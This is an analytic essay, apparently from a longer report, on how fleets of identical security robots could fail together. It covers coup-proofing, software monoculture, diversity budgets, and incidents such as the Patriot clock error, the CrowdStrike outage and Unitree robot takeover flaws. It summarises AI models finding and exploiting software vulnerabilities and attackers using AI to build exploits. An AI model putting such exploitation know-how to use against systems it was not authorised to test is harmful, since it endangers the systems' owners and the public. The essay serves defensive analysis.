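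Other researchers begin with protests and examine how the security forces responded. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and argued that nonviolent movements are better placed than violent ones to win soldiers over. *Disaggregating Defection* describes the evidence for this as limited and mixed, partly because earlier studies grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. It finds that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to bring about large shifts in loyalty, but only of certain types. A soldier who refuses to shoot at a crowd may still be unwilling to desert, let alone fight for the other side.

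Estimates of how often security forces defect also depend on which protests a study includes. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) started from mostly nonviolent protests with at least 1,000 participants and removed those that met with little repression, on the assumption that a ruler turns to the army only after the police have failed. That sample suits a study of armies in a crisis, but its defection rate would exaggerate how often security forces defect when faced with protests in general.

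### Dividing an army on purpose

Rulers spend a lot on keeping their military and police units apart, which they would not need to do if human forces reliably failed one unit at a time. Quinlivan studied "coup-proofing", meaning everything a regime does to prevent a military coup, in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers of these countries gave key posts to relatives and to members of trusted tribes or sects. They built second armies alongside the regular ones and set up several security agencies to watch the soldiers and each other.

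They also trained their regular officers well as a precaution against coups. Quinlivan argues that skilled officers can work out how many units they would need to defeat the second army, and that each additional unit means more messages between plotters and more chances for the secret police to intercept one.

Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, carried out the last of them and was still in power in 1999. He came closest to losing power in 1984, when he was recovering from an illness and suspected his brother Rifaat of wanting to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Hafez brought in other elite units to face them, and Rifaat backed down after a stand-off of more than a month.

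During the stand-off, the sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's brigades. Rulers recruit from a trusted sect because its members are likely to stay loyal as a group, but the same tie can also lead them to leave at the same time.

De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, summarises research on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. The research concerns counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing in which a ruler uses presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside military command to check the army. Coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état*, which combines statistics with sixteen case studies, finds that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, because they would lose out if the plotters won. This seems to matter more than the difficulty of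 coordinating a coup across forces with separate barracks and radios.

Counterbalancing does not make coup attempts less common, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin attributes this increase to resentment in the regular army, and finds that a coup is more likely to become a civil war when the security forces are divided. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but does not remove the risk.

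Some rulers recruit foreigners instead, with mixed results. Escribà-Folch and colleagues found that mutinies became more likely when a country began recruiting foreigners, probably because local soldiers feared for their pay and promotion. But once foreigners were in the ranks, war was no longer associated with a higher risk of mutiny, perhaps because the foreigners did some of the fighting.

These arrangements reduce fighting power. A second army may contain excellent units, but its separate chain of command makes it hard to use them where they are needed. Shortly before the 1973 war with Israel, the Soviet Union sent Egypt and Syria several hundred new T-62 tanks each. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to reserve divisions and Assad's guards, so the divisions that opened its attack had a careful plan and surprise but older tanks.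 The T-62s joined the battle later, in what Quinlivan calls a series of desperate attempts to break through. In 1990 Iraq's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without the knowledge of the army's chief of staff, by his own account.

### How human failure differs from a shared fault

In engineering terms, a collapsing army combines a common-cause failure with a cascade. Unpaid wages, a lost battle or a tie to the same sect weakens many units at once, and each defection then makes the next more likely. As with machines, even a slight correlation between battalions matters when there are many of them. So Scharre's contrast is too strong if it means human forces fail independently and machines do not.

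A weaker version of the contrast does hold up, and much of it is that human forces take longer to fail. The Petrograd garrison took about three days to dissolve after its first regiment mutinied. The Afghan cities fell in ten days and the Syrian army in eleven, after both armies had been decaying for years. A few days may be enough for a government to find money for wages, bring in loyal troops or strike a bargain, even if many governments waste them. The owner of the robots with the leap-day bug has no time to respond.

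Soldiers and police who share a grievance differ in how much they will risk over it, and some have reasons to stay loyal, such as better pay, a relative in the ruler's circle, or crimes they could be tried for if the ruler fell. A ruler therefore usually has some units that still obey, though they may be too few or in the wrong place, as in Syria.

A human army is also much harder to stop with one message. Japan's surrender comes closest to an exception. Emperor Hirohito announced it by radio on 15 August 1945, and millions of soldiers laid down their arms over the following weeks. But they already accepted his authority, and even then not all of them obeyed. Officers had tried to seize the recording the night before the broadcast, and one lieutenant, Hiroo Onoda, held out in the Philippines until 1974. Plotters who capture a radio station are trying to claim similar authority, but listeners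 can refuse to accept it, as they did with the Ghanaian lieutenant in 1967.

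## Software monoculture: the argument and its critics

Before an attacker can choose the best day to strike, someone has to find a vulnerability and build a working exploit. The more alike the force's machines are, the more of them the exploit puts at risk. Security experts call a population of machines running the same software a software monoculture, after the farming term for growing a single crop. They have argued about its dangers since the 1990s, mostly with office computers in mind.

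### The case against sameness

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley drew their argument against software monoculture from biology. Fire and disease do more damage in ecosystems dominated by a few species, and animals with little genetic variety tend to have more health problems. Computer makers try to make every copy of a system identical, so an attack developed on one machine will probably work on thousands. If attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular machine, only the most valuable machines would be worth attacking.

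If an exploit costs $1 million to develop and almost nothing to reuse, it costs $5,000 per robot against 200 identical robots and $100 per robot against 10,000. A ruler can make a human army more expensive to fight or bribe by doubling its size, but adding identical robots does not raise the price of the exploit.

The best-known version of the argument is a report by seven security experts, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*. Their target was Microsoft, whose Windows system then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. They argued that only two kinds of computer attack threaten a whole society. One hits something unique and essential, such as an airport's flight control. The other spreads from machine to machine, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had done among Windows computers. (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer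 to the next.)

Redundancy does not protect against a shared vulnerability, so Geer and colleagues recommended using a mix of operating systems. They said that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that makers should follow published standards so that different systems can work together.

Much of the report concerns the quality of Microsoft's software rather than its ubiquity. Its estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors rests on the rough assumption that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Another complaint was that Microsoft had been issuing a patch every six days, too often for most users to keep up. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Even if these criticisms of Windows in 2003 are all correct, they do not show that every uniform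 population is unsafe.

Geer and colleagues thought that advanced societies mostly protected valuable targets well, because professionals could guard them. They expected the worst cascades among home and office users, who know little about security. A robot force doesn't fit neatly into either category. Professionals can guard it, but its machines are identical, so an attacker who gets past the professionals once may compromise every machine.

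### The critics

Dave Aucsmith, then at Microsoft, replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that diversity costs money, which is why airlines do not buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. This is a fair point about offices, but a security force differs from an airline, which can cancel flights or hire other aircraft when its planes are grounded and has no enemy waiting to take advantage.

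In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts behind the 2003 report, still thought monoculture dangerous but found three weaknesses in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system are less alike than potatoes of one variety, because they have different settings, antivirus programs and network protections. Even the virulent Storm worm affected only one to ten million computers, out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down may be much safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, two or three systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow.

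The Storm example is less reassuring for a robot force, because the force's owner would probably give every robot the same settings, network and updates. That would remove the accidental variety that protected most of the world's computers.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) makes the most careful case for uniformity. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is not the Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report.) *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a report on a workshop for the US Air Force, gives a fuller version of the argument. The Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Birman and Schneider divide attacks into three types according to who introduced the weakness.

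A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a machine, such as leaving the factory password in place. Uniformity helps prevent these attacks because experts can work out one safe set-up and lock it. If technicians instead set up 1,000 robots separately, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, about ten would be open to attack.

A technology attack exploits an error in the software's design or code. Geer's argument is about this kind of attack, which uniformity makes worse.

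A trust attack works because machines on one network tend to trust each other. If a patrol robot accepts map data from any other robot in the force, an attacker who controls one can send false maps to the rest. Diversity makes this easier, since each additional type of robot brings its own vulnerabilities and the attacker needs to break into only one type. Birman and Schneider propose limiting how much the machines trust one another.

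They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops, mainly because they believed that configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in. They admitted that they had no data on this and thought the National Security Agency probably did. They also warned that current attacks were a poor guide to future ones, because a hostile state has no reason to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work. Once the uniform configuration had blocked the easy attacks, attackers would turn to errors in the software itself. An army's most capable enemies would have the resources to do this, and the Air Force's uniformity would help them.

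### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a government has 1,000 robots and $10 million to spend on securing their software. Suppose breaking a platform, meaning one complete set of software, costs an attacker as much as the government spent securing it. If every robot runs the same platform, an attacker who spends $10 million gets the whole force. If the government divides the robots and the money equally among five platforms, breaking all five still costs $10 million, but breaking one costs only $2 million and gives the attacker 200 robots.

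If a budget B is split evenly across k platforms, each costs only B/k to break, and breaking all of them still costs B. The table shows how many robots an attacker could take over.

| Attacker's budget | One platform | Two platforms | Five platforms | Ten platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $5 million | 0 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| $9 million | 0 | 500 | 800 | 900 |
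| $10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, diversity is a bad investment. An attacker with less than $10 million can compromise none of the uniform force but can usually compromise some of a varied one, and an attacker with $10 million can compromise all of either.

Diversity looks better if money buys the attacker only a chance of success. Suppose that chance depends on the ratio of the attacker's spending to the government's, and is currently 10%. The uniform force then has a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 robots. If both sides split their money equally across five platforms, the ratio stays the same, so each platform has a 10% chance of falling. If the five attempts are independent, the attacker has a 41% chance of breaking at least one platform but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking all five. Diversity therefore leaves the average loss at 100 robots, but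 makes total loss much rarer and partial losses more common.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the compromised robots do. If 200 robots stop, the other 800 can probably cover for them. If 200 armed robots start obeying the attacker, a partial failure may be as bad as a total one, and the owner might prefer the single platform that is hardest to compromise.

The result also depends on protection being proportional to spending. Testers usually find the easy bugs first, so the last million dollars may buy less protection than the first. If the cost of breaking a platform grew only with the square root of the money spent protecting it, breaking one of the five would cost about 45% as much as breaking the single platform, and breaking all five would cost about 2.2 times as much. But securing each platform requires its own experts. If the first $1 million per platform went on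 hiring and training them, the single platform would have $9 million left for protection, while the five would have $5 million between them. Defeating the varied force would then cost an attacker little more than half as much as defeating the uniform one.

The attacker also needs all five exploits ready at once. Suppose each vulnerability independently has a 50% chance of being patched before the attack. A single exploit will still work half the time, but all five will work only one time in 32. This favours diversity if the government mainly fears a total collapse. But if the five platforms share a radio program, or if a robot of one type can give orders to the others, one exploit may be enough to compromise the whole force, and it will cost less because the government spent less on each platform.

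The number of available platforms limits how far a buyer can diversify. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but thought it almost impossible to find more than three. A large government could pay for new platforms, but each would have far fewer users to find its bugs than a commercial product has.

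### Different copies of the same program

A second platform needs its own developers and testers, but a computer can automatically produce many versions of a single program. A program called a compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. Many translations do the same job, but an ordinary compiler picks the same one every time. In automated software diversity, the compiler makes some of these choices at random, or the machine does so when it loads the program.

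Randomly varying a program's memory layout can defeat attacks that depend on exact locations in memory. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites a record of where the program should go next, which lets the attacker redirect it. The attacker must know how far away that record is. Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding at random, and this stopped a simple attack on a Linux printing program. The two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed as before.

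Microsoft adopted a form of the idea in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would include what eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) called code-scrambling diversity. Geer, who had lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the 2003 report, felt vindicated. In *E unibus pluram*, Franz proposed going further, with a "multicompiler" in an app store that would make a unique but functionally identical copy of a program for each download. If robots' software were varied this way, an attacker who captured and studied one robot would learn less about the others. *Composite Software Diversification* adds that varied copies hamper attackers who compare a program before and after a patch to find what the patch fixed.

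Birman and Schneider favour this combination of one carefully examined system and copies that differ internally. It avoids most of the disadvantages of splitting the budget, because developers still write and test a single program. But debugging is harder, because engineers may have to identify which copy failed before they can find out why.

*SoK*, a survey of the field, emphasises that the protection is a matter of chance. Suppose an attack works only on copies with one memory layout out of 256. If the attacker sends it to 1,000 robots, it will take over about four of them. On the rest, it will reach the wrong part of memory and probably crash the program. An owner who fears hijacking would welcome this, but an enemy who only wanted to stop the force would have almost completely succeeded. Schneider makes the same objection, noting that combat and command depend on systems staying available.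 Robots that restart by themselves could recover, unless the attacker keeps repeating the attack.

Every copy is also still meant to behave in the same way, so any mistake in the intended behaviour is present in all of them. The leap-day bug would still stop ten robots with ten different memory layouts, and all ten would accept a forged order if the rules for checking orders were wrong. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that many security holes are of this kind. A standard can contain such a hole too, and separately written programs that follow it may then share it.

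### AI systems that find vulnerabilities

Most of this debate took place when finding a serious vulnerability took a rare expert and a lot of time. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

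By April 2026 AI could also write the exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model from the AI company Anthropic had found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and found dozens of flaws. One was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but the new one did so 181 times.

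Attackers soon had such help too. In May, *Google Reports a First* (Rowe, 2026) described the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. In November, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) described how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a plugin used by more than 40,000 websites.

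Cheap discovery weakens the case for buying several platforms, because a state that can search each one for $20,000 can easily afford to search five. But the owner of the force can run the same searches before the software goes into any robot. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release after an early version of the Anthropic model found them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that expensive discovery had favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for one bug while defenders had to find them all. Since "the defects are finite", defenders who can search cheaply might eventually remove every one.

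That hope assumes the program doesn't change for long enough, but a force's software would keep changing. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, with new bugs appearing as fast as AI can find them. Ghanem adds an untested hypothesis that if related models write, defend and test the same software, they may overlook the same flaws at every stage. An enemy with a different model might find those flaws.

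Owners must also repair what they find. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, judged that the technology favours defenders as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

Quick patching matters more than it used to, because a patch helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. Carlini and colleagues gave their model a list of 100 known Linux flaws, most of which it could have learned about from public patches. It picked out 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that by November Google had found an AI tool designed for this purpose. Even a rumour of a flaw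 can be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, knowing only roughly what it was about.

Needing only one repair is a bigger advantage for the uniform fleet in this race, because the owner of five platforms may have to win five such races. But if the uniform fleet's owner takes a month to test each update, or cannot reach many of its robots by radio, an attacker may within a day have an exploit that works on every unpatched robot. Keeping the code secret would not prevent this for long, because the Anthropic model could also reconstruct readable code from a compiled program, such as one copied from a captured robot.

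Automated diversity still gave some protection against the Anthropic model. The model found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit them, because Linux has several layers of defence, including a randomised memory layout. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four vulnerabilities, sometimes using one just to discover the memory layout. These results are from April 2026, and a stronger model may need less help.

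On balance, AI discovery of software flaws seems to favour the owner of a uniform fleet who can search the code before release and update every robot within hours, but it favours the attacker if updates take weeks. Owners of ordinary computers can disconnect them when a patch is late. In October 2026, some website operators in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026). A government that disconnected its robots during a war would disable its own army.

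## How one fault reaches every machine

Fleets of identical machines also fail when nobody is attacking them. The cause may be a long-hidden bug, a bad update or the loss of a service they all depend on. An attacker can also make a fault spread from one machine to the next, although the best-documented cases in robots are demonstrations.

### A hidden bug meets the same condition

Navigators count longitude up to 180 degrees east or west of Greenwich, so an aircraft flying west across the Pacific jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. When the F-22s in Scharre's date-line example did this in February 2007, on the way from Hawaii to Japan, their navigation consoles all crashed at the same moment, according to The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007). The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) adds that the failure hampered communications.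 Several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems, and one reached the maker, Lockheed Martin, for advice in mid-air. The fighters got back to Hawaii with the help of their refuelling tankers, which had a different design and could still navigate.

Accounts differ on how many jets were involved. Scharre gives eight, The Honolulu Advertiser six, and FlightGlobal reported that twelve had turned back. Engineers found the fault within hours and corrected it within days. Ten F-22s landed in Japan about a week after the failed attempt, according to *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, an Air Force news item (Johnson, 2007). The rest of the fleet, roughly 87 jets in all, needed the same repair. Conditions for the repair were about as good as possible, since it was peacetime and the jets were back at a large base.

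The Patriot air-defence system had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds to predict where an incoming missile would be. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one third cannot be written exactly in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Its calculated time therefore fell behind by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour since the last restart.

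The radar searched for a missile only in a limited area around its predicted position. That area shifted about 7 metres off target for every hour the system ran. After about 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, enough to leave Iraq's Scud missiles outside the area.

On 25 February 1991, six Patriot batteries were protecting the airfields and ports of Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. One of them, Alpha Battery, had been running for more than 100 hours, and its accumulated clock error had shifted the radar's search area by nearly 700 metres. It did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

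The other five batteries presumably had the same fault, but each had its own clock, and a battery whose crew had restarted it that morning would have tracked the missile. But the war made a shared failure more likely, because the threat of Scuds gave every crew the same reason to leave its battery running. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for a few hours at one site and then move.

A fleet can also stop because of its own safety features. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when those running Lattice, an autonomy program from the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts the report. More than a dozen boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.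 They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration at once. Anduril wrote "We do fail … a lot" in a blog post responding to the press coverage.

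Idling is usually a sensible response to an input that a drone boat can't use. Engineers call a fault "fail-stop" if it makes a machine stop acting, and generally prefer it to a "fail-harmful" fault, which makes the machine act wrongly. However, a dozen boats drifting in a harbour may block it, while a single boat is only a nuisance.

A fail-harmful fault occurred in another test of drone boats a month later. Katrina Manson describes it in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted as Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that let one boat switch to autonomous mode while a crewed boat was still towing it. The drone's software, from the company L3Harris, required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the boat it was tied to. The drone swerved, capsized the towboat, and advanced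 towards the captain in the water. Two other crews came to the rescue, and the captain escaped serious injury. The accident took three minutes.

Only one boat went out of control because only one received the message. If the operator's console had sent it to every boat in the test, the same mistake could have caused several accidents at once. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands.

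### A bad update

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 universal time on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines a small file describing new attack techniques to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Most of these machines received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it, at a rate of more than 100,000 a minute. The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes.

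CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch: files of this type could refer to 21 items of data, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Until July, every such file, including those used in the company's tests, had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it. The new file was the first to require a particular value, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike had a separate program to catch faulty files, but it was also designed for 21 items.

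The bug had been on customers' computers since a release in February, and the July file only triggered it. Several earlier files of the same type had worked without problems, which gave the company false confidence in the next one.

Withdrawing the file did not revive the computers that had crashed, because CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up and an affected machine tended to crash again before it could download a correction. According to GeekWire, the remedy was to start each computer in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the file. People had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and about 99% were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash. If the machines had been patrol robots, technicians would also have had to find them before repairing them.

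The outage also affected police and emergency services. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes 911 centres in Phoenix and Portland that could still take calls but had to handle them without their computer systems. Police in Middletown, Ohio, told the public that 911 calls were not getting through and gave out other numbers. In Columbus, police could not look up licence plates from their cars, and firefighters could not receive dispatch information in theirs. Portland's dispatch system was running again by 6 a.m., according to OPB's *Global CrowdStrike outage affects Portland tech systems* (2024), about nine hours after CrowdStrike sent the file.

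These services, and the airlines and banks that failed the same night, had all bought CrowdStrike's security software without choosing to share anything with one another. An analyst looking for common causes in advance might well have counted the software as a defence rather than a shared component.

### Losing a shared service

In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats off from their operators during a test, leaving them adrift off California for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported the incident for Reuters from internal Navy documents in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. Repairing a boat would not have restored the link, and the test could resume only once communications returned.

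Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy who destroyed a few would hardly weaken it. But one company controls them all as a single network, and having thousands of them did not prevent a worldwide outage.

The Navy had already run into a different weakness in April 2025, when it controlled several boats and flying drones at once. Together, the vehicles needed so much data that Starlink struggled to keep them connected. The Navy's safety report also cited problems with the radios and with another company's network equipment. Testing one boat at a time would not reveal this kind of failure, because it comes from the combined demand of many vehicles. A government that sent out its whole force on the first day of an uprising might overload a service that had worked well on ordinary patrols.

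The owner of a service may also withdraw it. Jeans notes that Elon Musk once withdrew a service from Ukrainian troops, and adds that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic exposed a similar dependence on AI vendors. Robots that sent their camera images to one large model in a distant data centre would need the owner to keep providing the model and the connection to keep working.

A second service is the obvious remedy, but buyers may not find one as good. Clayton Swope of CSIS told Jeans that without Starlink the American government would have no access to a global network of low-orbit communications satellites. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, thought a cheap service that works almost everywhere was worth the risk of an outage. The Pentagon's chief information officer said that the department uses several resilient systems, but having several networks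 doesn't prevent two dozen boats from relying on one.

### An exploit that passes between machines

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, and gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control. A hijacked robot could then find and take over others nearby without the attacker's help.

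Makris was worried because police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models and had ignored attempts to warn them. Unitree had stopped replying to the researchers in July. After they went public, the company said it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out soon. Makris warned that an attacker could stop a hijacked robot from installing new software, so sending out a repair might not be enough.

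In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more flaws, in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Laflamme tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room. A change Unitree made to its cloud service in July had already broken the exact method he demonstrated. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it. OODA Loop reported that in security tests and competitions in Shanghai, one hijacked robot similarly infected another that was not connected to any network.

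An infection passing between two robots in a room is very weak evidence of how fast it would spread through a fleet. If every infected robot infected one more each hour, there would be 128 infected robots after seven hours, starting from one, and all 200 robots in a police force would be infected during the eighth. But Bluetooth has a short range, so robots on separate streets might go days without infecting one another. They would be closest together when charging at the depot, so an owner who recalled every robot at the first strange behaviour might spread the infection to the rest of the fleet.

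Central control can also make repair faster. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners that let someone with one machine's credentials send commands to others in the same region. The maker fixed it on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. Robot makers are often slower. A database of robot flaws launched in December 2026 had confirmed evidence of a repair for only 127 of 255 flaws, or about half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no repair for three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One of the flaws could let an attacker on the robot's local network shut out the operator.

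### How armed forces buy faults

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that military accidents often stem from how armed forces bought their software, sometimes decades earlier. Existing explanations mostly focus on what happens after a system enters service. The theory of normal accidents holds that accidents are inevitable in very complex systems where small problems escalate quickly. A rival theory holds that some organisations, such as the US Navy's nuclear branches, avoid accidents by trusting experienced operators and learning from mistakes.

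Armed forces usually buy software through the waterfall model, a fixed sequence in which they set the requirements and contractors then design, write and test the program. Users see the program only near the end, when changing the design is too expensive, so they may get confusing controls, and the developers may never learn how they will use the system. Ding cites an Army psychologist who recalled that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could change its settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

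The failure at Dhahran fits this account. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot's managers in Alabama learned from Israeli data that the radar's aim drifted after eight hours of continuous running. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times", but gave no figure because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for the error to matter. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

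Ding attributes the delay to the specialists giving the repair low priority, while Army officials told GAO that arranging transport in wartime took time. Both may be true, but a message telling crews to restart every few hours would have needed no transport.

Ding proposes developing software in short cycles, with users involved from the start. The evidence is four cases, three of them accidents. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot systems attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS John McCain was in a collision that killed ten sailors in 2017. In the fourth case, the 2021 airlift from Kabul, software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that works in short cycles, did better. These cases can show that buying practices contributed to accidents, but not how often they do.

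A force that updates its software every week could quickly repair an error like the Patriot's, but it also has 52 chances a year to send out a bad update.

### Staged release, rollback and separate channels

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The owner first sends the update to a small trial group, which engineers call a canary. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the update goes to a larger group, and so on until every machine has it.

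CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some machines one or two versions behind. But the July file was of a type designed for responding quickly to new threats, and the company sent it to everyone at once. Staying a version behind gave no protection if the older version also had the bug. CrowdStrike has since added trial groups and staged releases for these files, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

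A robot force would have similar files, such as maps, lists of wanted people and descriptions of enemy vehicles. Its owner might well think of them as information rather than software, and send them out without the tests a new program would get. They are also the files a commander is most likely to want immediately.

How long should a trial last? The CrowdStrike file caused crashes so quickly that an hour on a few hundred varied computers would probably have been enough. Rarer faults take longer to appear. Suppose a new version gives each robot a 1% chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. If n robots try it for d days, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

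1 − 0.99^(nd)

Ten robots on trial for one day have less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A 95% chance requires about 300 robot-days, such as 100 robots for three days or ten robots for a month. Even then, the trial works only if it includes the conditions that trigger the fault. A trial in June will not reveal a leap-day bug, and robots in a quiet suburb will not encounter the smoke and crowds of a riot.

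Rollback means returning a machine to the version it ran before. To do this on its own after a crash, the machine needs a stored copy of the old version and a small, separate program that can restore it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but people still had to repair many that had crashed. Rollback would not have helped the F-22s or the Patriots unless an earlier version had been free of the bug. Rollback also reopens any vulnerability that the update had closed.

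An owner can also divide the fleet between separate update channels, with different servers, release dates and staff to approve releases. A mistake in one channel then stays there, and an attack on its update servers may too. This works only if the owner keeps the channels apart, since two channels that deliver the same untested file on the same afternoon offer little more protection than one. Updating half the force a week later gives that half a week's warning of bad updates but leaves it with known flaws for an extra week.

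### Why war and unrest shorten the wait

All these precautions require the owner to leave some machines out of date, out of action or under observation for a while. Each of the six changes the Army made to the Patriot's software during the Gulf crisis required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, while Scuds might arrive. The drone boat that capsized its towboat was part of a programme with less than two months left to deliver thousands of drones, and Manson writes that pressure was building. A ruler facing crowds in the capital may not want to hold back even a tenth of the robots for a trial.

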